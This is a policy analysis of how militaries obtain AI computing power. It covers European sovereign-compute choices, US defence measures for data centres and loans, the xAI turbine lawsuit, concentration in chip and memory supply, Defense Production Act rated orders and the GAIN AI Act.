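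| Operation | Yes, until it needs parts or support from HPE | Yes if local staff run it, until it needs updates or repairs from Google |
| Ownership | Apparently yes | Depends on the contract |
| Manufacture | No | No |

The French have more freedom than the similarity between the table's two columns suggests. AMIAD's engineers can train their own models on Asgard, or adapt models whose weights are public, and no outsider can withdraw the resulting models. If HPE ended its support, the supercomputer would age but still work. A Google customer has bought a whole cloud, including Google's software for storing data, managing users and running models. That system would also keep working if Google withdrew, but it would stop getting security fixes, and the customer would eventually have to move everything to another company's software.

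The German and British choice has advantages too. Google's engineers maintain a product that many customers use, while a ministry with its own supercomputer needs specialists who can use it well. France had to build that expertise first. AMIAD was hiring its hundredth engineer when the ministry announced the order. A smaller country might not find a hundred such people willing to work for its army.

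Neither approach gives the buyer any control over manufacture. Europe has no established maker of frontier accelerators, so those in Asgard almost certainly came from an American designer and an Asian factory. When they are out of date, France will have to buy replacements from the same few companies.

### A European accelerator

Some European officials want to address this dependence at the chip design stage. In September 2026 SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, and NADI, its new Dutch counterpart, announced a €40 million competition to design AI chips with the help of AI. It is the agencies' first joint programme (Tech.eu, *SPRIND and NADI launch €40M challenge to reinvent European chip design*, 2026). They hope to cut chip development time from years to weeks (Stanciuc, *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI*, 2026).

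The competition will run for 20 months. Seven teams will get €2.6 million each, and three finalists will then get €7 million each, according to Hart (2026), in *SPRIND, NADI Launch €40M AI-Native Chip Design Challenge*. The teams will work on two slow parts of chip design. One is *architecture exploration*, in which engineers compare many arrangements of processors and memory before choosing one. The other is *verification*, in which they check that the design does what it should. Verification takes so long because once a factory has made a faulty chip, the designer has to correct the design and pay for another batch.

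NADI's co-founder Jelle Prins compares running finished models on Nvidia's powerful chips to "doing your shopping with a truck", according to a caption in The Irish Times' *German and Dutch strategic innovation agencies to collaborate on AI chip design* (2026). He doesn't propose to copy Nvidia. A chip that only has to run models could be simpler and use less power. This would suit armed forces, because most will run far more models than they train, and vehicles have little electricity to spare. Private investors also see an opening. The Dutch chip company Euclyd, which wants to reduce the power and cost of AI, recently raised €200 million and teamed up with a memory company, according to IO+'s *After €200M round, EUCLYD teams with FMC on sovereign AI* (2026).

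If the competition succeeds, a European company could replace Nvidia as the designer of some accelerators, mainly for running models, and Washington would have less say over who may buy them. But the company would still need high-bandwidth memory, probably from South Korea or the American firm Micron, and a foundry, which for the most advanced chips most likely means TSMC in Taiwan. Europe already makes the rarest tool in the supply chain, the Dutch machine that prints the most advanced chips, but it lacks the factories that use it at the frontier.

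European companies can already build the computers around the chips. The French company Bull is to deliver a €388 million supercomputer to Finland in 2027 under a joint European programme, according to Rahmoune (2026), in *Supercalculateurs*. It will use AMD accelerators. A European company could therefore build the next Asgard, and France would depend on one less American company, but it would still need American chips. The German-Dutch competition has about a tenth of the budget of the Finnish supercomputer, which is enough to test whether AI can speed up chip design but far too little to bring a frontier accelerator to market.

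### The case for relying on an ally

A European ministry could avoid most of this trouble by buying American and trusting the alliance. ICLE's *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) warns Europe against withdrawing from "the only frontier-compute stack that currently exists". It recommends that governments make data centres easier to build through faster permits, more electricity and deeper capital markets. It also recommends that they strengthen Europe's position within the Western system of technology controls. ICLE sees the gap between frontier AI and the next-best systems widening. If so, an army that insists on home-grown systems gives up more capability each year.

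American suppliers are also usually cheaper. The large cloud companies can deliver capacity faster and for less than a government that starts from nothing, partly because their size gives them bargaining power with Nvidia, as Quartz points out. A government can also rent machines in another country instead of paying to build its own. That may suit a health ministry, but it works less well for secret military data, which most governments won't send abroad even to save money.

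CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* objects that many governments now demand much more than security requires. They used to ask for strong protection and local data centres, and now want full control of operations and sometimes majority local ownership. The paper argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. That is plausible for a national language model, which a country can own and still run on rented machines. It is less plausible for a military that has to keep working during a dispute with the cloud company's government.

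Supporters of the alliance also see the dependence as useful, because forces that use the same systems can share data and plan together more easily. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has promoted a plan in which "aligned partners build the AI ecosystem of tomorrow", from minerals to models. The partners would depend on each other. The United States needs Dutch lithography machines as much as the Netherlands needs American accelerators, so each has a reason to keep supplying the other.

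Mutual dependence protects the Netherlands better than it protects most allies, because few other countries make something that American chip companies can't do without. Political relations can change much faster than a ministry can replace its computers. Anthropic could go to court when the US government acted against it, but another country's ministry that lost access to American hardware would find it harder to get a remedy from an American judge.

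The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* describes a trade-off in which no state can have the most control, the best access to frontier systems and fully coherent policy at once. For a defence ministry, the trade-off varies by task. Most staff could draft letters and order supplies on a rented American model, and if they lost access they would work more slowly for a while. A ministry has better reason to pay for control of the tasks it would have to carry out even against Washington's wishes, such as analysing its own secret intelligence or running its air defences. For those tasks, it can buy machines and spare parts in advance, hold a model's weights itself, and employ people who can run both the machines and the model. France has done some of this with Asgard, at far less cost than designing and making its own chips.

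## What the defence label has changed in land, loans and law

The United States already has most of the legal control over AI suppliers that European governments want. Its officials instead use the language of national defence to help companies build faster. During 2026 they have offered developers land on Army bases, declared the electricity grid essential to defence, discussed lending billions of dollars to a cloud company and tried to end a pollution lawsuit against an AI developer. Companies clearly gain from these measures. The armed forces might gain computing capacity reserved for them or cleared for classified work, or a financial return. If they get neither, they have only an assurance that the country has more computing than before.

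### Army land for private data centres

In July 2025, six months before Hegseth promised data centres on military land, Trump signed an executive order on data centre permits that directed the defence secretary to identify suitable sites on bases and lease them competitively. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Army had received 200 proposals in response to a general call for ideas from industry, and was going ahead with data centres among other projects.

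On 19 November the Army invited companies to bid for land at nine bases, each in a different state, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas (J News Network, *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers*, 2026). *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) gives the main terms. Leases last 25 years, with a possible extension, and bids are due by 18 January 2027. The Army would prefer a power plant with a commercial data centre beside it. It will consider a power plant alone but will reject any bid for a data centre alone.

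The Army evidently wants electricity more than computing. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a developer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. This is a real military benefit whatever happens to the AI industry, because a base with its own power can keep working after a storm or an attack on the grid.

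The benefit in computing is much harder to find. The Army requested "commercial power generation facilities and data centers" in a notice quoted in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026). None of the reported terms reserves any computing for the Army or limits whom the tenant may serve, so a tenant could presumably rent the whole building to civilian customers. Secret work needs physically separate machines, so even on a base the developer would have to build a separate area for the military.

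The Army could still negotiate for one. It could also ask for the right to take over some of the machines in an emergency, much like the priority agreements the White House wants with cloud companies. It would do best to ask before signing, because a tenant with a 25-year lease has little reason to give up capacity later.

The financial return is also uncertain. The law that the armed services normally use to lease land requires tenants to pay at least market value, in cash or in kind. According to Federal News Network's *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (2026), the Army wants "energy resilience" in return, so tenants may well pay their rent by supplying backup power.

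### Objections in Congress

Three House Democrats complained about data centres on military bases in July, before the Army published its offer, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. John Garamendi of California called AI data centres "extraordinary consumers of both energy and water" and questioned whether they belonged on bases. Mike Levin, also of California, said they were not right for every community, but he was more concerned that Hegseth and the Pentagon had not properly briefed Congress. Marcy Kaptur of Ohio said Congress had an obligation to defend people and shouldn't "stick our heads in the sand".

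Garamendi proposed amendments to the House version of the annual defence policy bill. Lawmakers wanted one provision to require the Pentagon to brief Congress on how a data centre would affect nearby communities before construction began, and another to require annual reports on these effects. Neither provision would let Congress block a project, and neither would require the Pentagon to explain how much computing the armed forces would get from it.

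Raw Story reports that the Pentagon did not reply. The Army's November terms partly address the complaint about energy by requiring tenants to generate their own power, but the reported terms don't cover water. A private power plant can also create a new dispute with neighbours, as happened to xAI in Mississippi.

Local opposition to data centres is growing. According to Cook, an August survey by the University of Pennsylvania found that about three in five American adults opposed new ones in their area. Shortly before the Army's offer became public, the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause in building them on public land. Data centres on bases could face similar opposition even though the federal government already owns the land, because people living nearby share the base's air and often its water.

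### The April determinations on electricity

The administration has also applied the defence label to the grid as a whole. In April 2026 Trump issued two determinations under section 303 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government support industries the military needs. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) summarises both. In the first, Trump found that the strained grid was a growing threat to national defence, and that grid equipment and its suppliers were essential. In the second, he found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding up large energy projects that the country needed for its defence.

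The president must normally make a section 303 determination before the government can buy equipment, promise to buy it or subsidise the factories that make it. The determination doesn't itself spend money or require companies to do anything. The government's power to make companies prioritise defence orders comes from a different part of the act. The military benefit depends on which projects the government later supports, because a new electrical transformer could supply an ammunition factory or a data centre that runs a shopping chatbot.

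Those two uses already compete in the area served by PJM Interconnection, which runs the power market for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. The region is important to the defence industry because, according to a CSIS analysis cited by Sofi, it has 55% of American titanium capacity, 50% of aluminium capacity, 31% of steel capacity and 12% of semiconductor manufacturing capacity. CSIS estimates that if the United States mobilised for war against an equal opponent, munitions and drones would account for about 60% of the extra energy that defence manufacturers needed. Meanwhile, companies plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centres in the region, equal to about 30% of its peak demand in the summer of 2025.

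The case for calling the grid defence infrastructure is therefore strong, and it doesn't depend on AI. It can also be a reason to slow down data centres. Weapons factories will be better off if the government uses its new powers to add power stations and lines faster than data centres add demand, but they will have less electricity to spare in a war if demand grows faster.

Electricity customers may also end up paying to supply data centres that are never built. PJM secures power up to three years ahead, based on forecasts of demand. A developer may apply to several utilities with the same project before choosing a site, so the forecasts can count the same demand more than once. The auction for 2027/28 brought in about $16.4 billion. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that the total would have been about $6.5 billion lower without data centres in the forecast. About $6.2 billion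 of that difference came from expected new demand, mostly from data centres that were not yet running. Sofi warns that the calculation largely holds the supply of power fixed, so it doesn't prove that data centres alone caused the high price. Even so, a shell factory in the region probably pays some of the extra cost, as other customers do.

In March the large technology companies signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. But federal regulators oversee the wholesale market while states mostly set the rates that customers pay, and Sofi notes that no institution has authority over both. Trump's findings have not stopped states from intervening. Less than three months after he issued them, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped new hyperscale data centres for a year to keep residents from paying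 for infrastructure that might never be needed.

### The loan to Fluidstack

The Pentagon can also lend to companies that build AI infrastructure. On 10 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, the cloud company whose chief executive calls compute a national asset, according to RYT9's *เพนตากอนเจรจาปล่อยกู้สตาร์ตอัปคลาวด์ AI Fluidstack 5 พันล้านดอลล์*. The money would come from the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon set up to lend to industries that matter to national security. The office had mostly supported rare earths, other critical minerals and drones, according to 凤凰网's *AI烧钱烧到五角大楼坐不住，50亿美元加码基础设施* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's report.

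Fluidstack would use the loan to strengthen the American supply chain for data centres and increase production of some of their components, not to build a new data centre. The armed forces would therefore get no computing directly, but they might benefit from a more secure supply of parts, particularly if these include power equipment that bases and weapons factories also need. In August the government had tightened restrictions on some foreign-made power equipment, partly because AI data centres use so much of it, so there is a plausible security reason to make more at home.

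The loan would be large for Fluidstack, which has about 700 employees. It is more than twice the $2.3 billion the company raised in two recent rounds of private investment, which valued it at about $18 billion. It is also more than half the ceiling of the Pentagon's main cloud contract, although Fluidstack would have to repay the loan. The clearest benefit to the government is the interest it would earn. Some of its financing deals also include shares or warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, but there are no reports yet on whether this deal would include them.

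Fluidstack works with Google and Anthropic, so one part of the department would be financing a business that builds data centres for a company that another part has labelled a supply chain risk. This is consistent with a general aim of strengthening American industry, but makes little sense as a way to obtain computing for the armed forces.

The talks have apparently not led to a loan. In late November ProPublica reported that the same office was considering a $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation, which builds automated factories for weapons parts. Faisal (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian*, says this would be ten times larger than any recent Pentagon loan, which would rule out a completed $5 billion loan. Based on what is publicly known, PsiQuantum is further along than Fluidstack, with its conditional commitment of $150 million.

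The Hadrian talks also show why the terms of such loans matter. *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026) reports that Hadrian recently received a major investment from the venture capital firm of Donald Trump Jr., the president's son. The Pentagon says the loan talks are at an early stage and disputes the $15 billion figure. The Office of Strategic Capital can provide more than $200 billion in financing over the next few years, so it will often face questions about loans like this one. Those questions would be easier to answer if the office published what each borrower had to do for national defence in return.

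### The turbines in Mississippi

The administration has made its most specific claim about a commercial AI site in a court case against xAI. On 14 April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters when regulators do not. The plaintiffs say xAI installed gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, its data centre across the state line in Memphis. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint counted at least 27 turbines, which could generate 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The plaintiffs' lawyers have since raised the count to 59.

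The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replies that it relied on Mississippi's environmental regulator, which had told it that the turbines were exempt because they stood on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months.

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed for good. According to Harvard EELP's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, the government had never before intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the department wrote that the NAACP was threatening national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations.

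Their evidence came from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He called the continued operation of xAI's model Grok "a matter of paramount national security", and said it was one of only three models suitable for critical work on secret and top secret networks. He said Grok had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets through Maven during the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. Terrill reported that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day, or about 1.5 billion words, on the top secret network.

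This is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs the turbines. Analysts also had access to Claude in Maven during the war with Iran, so it is hard to know how much of the targeting to credit to Grok. The number of targets measures speed, and a judge can't tell from it whether they were the right ones. More importantly, classified work has to run on separate machines, so troops could presumably keep using their current version of Grok if Colossus 2 shut down.

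Stanley argued more convincingly that closing the power plant would reduce xAI's capacity to train and improve Grok, making it harder for the Pentagon to keep up with adversaries. The Washington court recognised the same dependence on future versions in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon was also still replacing Claude in June, so it had few alternatives. But the NAACP was asking for the plant to stop only until xAI met the permit and pollution rules, and the company could shorten the stoppage by complying or finding other power. Stanley also warned of "limited reserve compute capability", though the motion's summary of his declaration mentions no agreement to set aside any of Colossus 2 for the military.

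The Justice Department did not want the judge to weigh its reasons for ending the suit, writing that they "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case". It argued that the executive alone decides whether to enforce federal law, so it could end the suit whatever its reasons were. The plaintiffs' lawyers reject the security claim. "This isn't about national security," says Laura Thoms of Earthjustice in the group's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI*. She accuses the government of protecting wealthy companies from pollution law.

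Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act that gave it that power, according to the order quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that she called the national security argument irrelevant to the motion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court had already refused to pause the case, although xAI had told it that the military relies on Grok for targeting. On 23 October the government tried again with a claim against the NAACP that repeated Stanley's statements. A week later Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the suit, ruling that the turbines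 were not exempt from the permit rules as "mobile sources".

Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but the government's involvement may have given the company more time. Brown had scheduled a hearing for 24 August on a request to stop the turbines during the case, and that request was still pending in late October.

### Benefits and duties compared

The last column of the table lists what the government could make the company do for the military under each measure.

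| Measure | Benefit to the company | Benefit to the military | Enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army land at nine bases (bids due January 2027) | A 25-year lease for a commercial power plant, with or without a data centre | Backup power and possibly rent. The reported terms reserve no computing | To power the base for 14 days if the grid fails, once a developer signs a lease |
| Defense Production Act determinations (April 2026) | A chance of federal purchases or subsidies | A stronger grid for bases and weapons factories, if the support reaches them | None until the government signs a contract |
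| Loan to Fluidstack (about $5 billion, under discussion in September 2026) | Money to expand component production | Interest, perhaps shares, and a more secure supply of parts. No reported computing | None yet. Repayment if the loan goes ahead |
| Justice Department's intervention for xAI (since June 2026) | Government help against a shutdown and penalties | Possibly faster improvements to Grok. No known share of Colossus 2 | None from the intervention. xAI's duties come from its separate Pentagon contracts |

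## How few companies make frontier chips and who is served first

The armed forces need reserved computing mainly because money alone can't get them accelerators quickly. The newest accelerators all depend on the same few companies, memory makers can't keep up with demand, and the Pentagon is a small customer. In a shortage, how soon it is served depends more on law than on money, and American law has the least force over factories abroad.

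### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares. A market with a single seller scores 100², or 10,000, while one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. The US merger guidelines of 2023 treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

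In the second quarter of 2026, for example, SK Hynix had 50% of high-bandwidth memory revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913, which means the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal-sized suppliers.

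The index was about 4,250 a quarter earlier, when SK Hynix had 58%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Trouble with HBM4, the newest kind of memory, had delayed SK Hynix's approval by customers. Buyers can evidently switch suppliers when one has problems, but they have only three to choose from.

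The index also treats companies as independent, an assumption that suits merger regulation better than defence planning. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and a war on the peninsula could stop supply from both. If they count as one supplier, the index rises to about 7,200, equivalent to 1.4 suppliers of equal size.

TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures understate TSMC's importance for AI because they include older and simpler chips, such as those in cars and washing machines. The fourth-largest foundry, UMC, doesn't make leading-edge chips, and SMIC can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines. A designer of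 frontier accelerators wanting to leave TSMC could realistically turn only to Samsung and perhaps Intel. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that follows fabrication.

One way to measure concentration among accelerator designers is by the computing power they ship, which Voronoi's *Ranked* compares for five companies in the last quarter of 2025. The unit is the *H100-equivalent*, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, about 65.5% of the total, while Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000.

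| Step | Shares | Period | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML 100% | 2026 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Foundries, chips of all generations | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4%, UMC 3.9%, others smaller | Second quarter of 2026 | About 5,350 | 1.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Second quarter of 2026 | 3,913 | 2.6 |
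| Accelerators, by computing power | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 21.6%, AMD 5.0%, Amazon 4.9%, Huawei 2.9% | Fourth quarter of 2025 | About 4,820 | 2.1 |

虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives Nvidia a much higher share of the accelerator market, about 90%, which alone would make the index at least 8,100. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon have kept most of their chips for their own data centres, so those chips count as computing power but not as sales. A military that rents from a cloud company should look at the lower figure, because it can use Google's chips. One that wants accelerators on its own premises has mostly had to buy from Nvidia. That may be changing, since Google planned to open TPU sales to outside customers in 2026.

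Prices suggest the higher figure is closer to what most buyers experience. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400 to make, while Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's profit margin is around 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Customers with good alternatives would not pay that much. About 150 startups are working on AI chips, but most would have to use the same foundry and buy memory from the same three companies.

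China has reduced its reliance on Nvidia because American export controls gave it little choice. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia supplied 34% of the accelerators shipped there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 28%, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's summary of a Reuters report. So a large state can develop a second supplier within a few years. But China has far less computing power than the United States. At the end of 2025 its companies owned a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

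### Who owns the machines

That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which traces chips from designers to owners. The five largest American owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Epoch AI puts their combined share at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to around five million H100s.

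Governments used to own a far larger share of AI computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They found that companies' share of computing power rose from less than 40% to about 80%, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. Systems with mixed ownership make up the rest. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 Nvidia chips and cost about $200 million in today's money. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

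The gap opened because companies' best machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year, compared with 1.9 times for the public sector's. At those rates, the companies' lead grows about eightfold in six years. Weapons scientists could still do their work on the public machines, but companies had found a profitable use for much larger ones.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Governments publicise their machines more than companies do, so the true private share may be even higher, although secret military systems would lower it. Epoch AI's newer figures don't separate public from private owners, but they do limit how large the government share could be. If five companies had 71% at the end of 2025, all the world's governments together had less than 29%, because the remainder also includes xAI, CoreWeave, all of China's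 companies and everyone else.

### A $4 billion order

If the Pentagon bought 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, the chips would cost $4 billion, not including networking, cooling and buildings. The $40,000 price is an assumption, but it fits Epoch AI's estimates of $33,000 to $42,000 for each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems and $38,000 to $49,000 in the newer GB300.

Xinhua reported on 17 November 2026 that Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. The order would be about 3.5% of that quarter's revenue. If Nvidia delivered the chips over a year, the order would make up less than 1% of sales in each quarter.

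The leading cloud companies spend much more on chips than the Pentagon does, and they buy repeatedly. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data centre revenue through January 2026, by Nvidia's own account. If that still holds, each of them spends around $10 billion a quarter or more. A supplier that couldn't fill both orders would have an obvious commercial reason to serve one of these customers before the Pentagon.

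The order is also small enough for Nvidia to fill without disrupting its business, and Nvidia has reasons to please a government that decides where it may export. In a normal market, the Pentagon could therefore probably get its 100,000 chips by asking early and paying the going price. It would have much less influence over what Nvidia designed, or how long and on what terms Nvidia supported the chips.

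The market is unusual at the moment, mainly because of memory. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, which includes high-bandwidth memory, was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost five times that of a year before. Yet shipments grew by only about 4%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), citing Counterpoint Research. Counterpoint's analyst says that customers who used to haggle over price now compete to get any supply. Most of the big new factories won't open until 2028.

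The shortage has spread from accelerators to the ordinary memory in the servers around them. AI agents give conventional processors more work, and each conventional processor in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of memory, almost three times as much as in the previous generation. Military data centres need this memory too, and so do the laptops that armies buy.

Large customers have protected themselves with contracts. According to 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, American cloud companies negotiated multi-year supply agreements and then placed additional orders. About half of all memory purchases now have a price ceiling under such agreements. A buyer who arrives late with a one-year budget competes for the rest. The Pentagon often has to buy this way because Congress funds it a year at a time.

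### Jumping the queue with a rated order

Unlike Microsoft or Amazon, the Pentagon can place a *rated order* under Title I of the Defense Production Act. A company must fill a rated order before its unrated orders, even if another customer ordered first or would pay more. The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods. A "DX" rating, for a few programmes of the highest urgency, takes precedence over the ordinary "DO" rating. The Pentagon routinely puts ratings on its contracts. The law also protects a company from liability if a rated order delays its deliveries to other customers.

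For the 100,000 accelerators, it would work roughly like this:

1. The Pentagon places a rated order for servers with a company such as Dell or HPE.
2. The server maker schedules the order ahead of its commercial work and passes the rating on to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia sends the next suitable accelerators to the server maker, and its other customers wait a little longer.
4. Nvidia passes the rating on to its own suppliers. Those in the United States must comply, including TSMC's factory in Arizona. TSMC's factories in Taiwan and SK Hynix's in South Korea do not have to.

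The limit at the fourth step is less serious than it looks while the foreign factories are working. Nvidia keeps receiving new chips from TSMC whatever the Pentagon does, and American law can oblige it to deliver the first 100,000 to the military. Rated orders can't increase the total supply, but a buyer that needs 3.5% of one quarter's sales only has to be served first. If the chips stop arriving, rated orders fail because Nvidia has nothing to deliver.

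The Pentagon has tried to extend the system abroad through *security of supply arrangements* with allies, including the Netherlands and South Korea. Each government agrees to ask its companies to put the other's defence orders first. These arrangements depend on goodwill. SK Hynix might well agree to move a small Pentagon order forward, but American officials can't compel it to.

Allied armed forces are in a weaker position. A European ministry that buys from an American company can ask the Pentagon to sponsor a rating for its order. If the Pentagon agrees, the order moves ahead of those from commercial customers. If not, the ministry waits alongside those customers, behind the Pentagon's rated orders, and usually has less money than the cloud companies. Such a delay can happen without any hostility from Washington, so it is a separate risk from a deliberate cut-off.

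### Taking over machines that already run

In an emergency, the Pentagon could get computing sooner from accelerators already in data centres. The White House requested priority agreements for this purpose in its *AI Action Plan*, but apparently neither the Pentagon nor the cloud companies have announced one since. The reported terms of the May 2026 deals for classified networks do not give the Pentagon priority access to capacity.

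The Pentagon would need only a few agreements to gain access to much of the world's AI computing power. Four of the five largest owners, all except Meta, rent out computing and already share the Pentagon's main cloud contract. An agreement with Google alone would reach about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, although some of it is abroad.

The Defense Production Act covers services as well as goods, so the government could probably put a priority rating on a cloud contract without a special agreement. But a company that received such an order without warning would have to decide within hours whose work to interrupt. An agreement could settle that in advance, along with the price and the security checks. It could also set aside machines that already met the rules for classified work.

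According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and many frontier developers get almost all of theirs from cloud companies. If the Pentagon took over a large block of Microsoft's or Oracle's accelerators, it might interrupt the training of the next model the Pentagon itself needed. A sensible agreement would protect the developers that the armed forces rely on and interrupt less urgent customers' work first.

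### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress wanted to give every American buyer priority over China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (GAIN AI Act) would have required chip companies seeking a licence to export advanced AI chips to "countries of concern" to certify that they had first offered the chips to American customers. They would also have had to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The act would not have restricted sales to Germany or Japan.

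Supporters of the GAIN AI Act said that American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants. When the Senate passed it, Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, that was more powerful than the H100, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, written for an advocacy group. Whatever one thinks of exports to China, if TSMC and the memory makers can produce only so much, a chip made for a Chinese customer uses capacity that could have served an American one.

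Nvidia, which opposed the GAIN AI Act, said it never deprived American customers in order to serve others. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would also cover older chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules and which CSIS thought posed no threat. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that the certificates could weaken the American lead they were supposed to protect. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure. He thought China was quickly learning to do without American chips and that the United States should sell more widely.

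The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence policy bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no such provision. Sponsors from both parties then introduced separate bills in both chambers that autumn. In December, two people close to the negotiations told Nextgov/FCW that the act would not be in the final defence bill (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025), and Congress left it out.

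The claim that there was no shortage looks weaker now than it did then. If IDC's figures are right, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, almost seven times the Pentagon's hypothetical order, though these were not its best models. But the act would have done little for the armed forces in particular, because it gave first refusal to any American customer. The Pentagon would have moved ahead of Alibaba but stayed behind Amazon, whereas a rated order puts it ahead of both.

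### If China blockaded Taiwan

Neither law could do much if chips stopped leaving Taiwan. If China's navy and air force closed the island to ships and aircraft without bombing it, TSMC could not export wafers or finished accelerators. Its factories would probably stop soon too, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC for their accelerators, so switching designers would not help a customer. Server makers could still finish the machines for which they already had parts.

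SK Hynix and Samsung make memory chips in South Korea, where production could continue if ships still reached the ports. But TSMC makes the bottom layer of SK Hynix's HBM4 stacks, so SK Hynix's newest memory would run short too.

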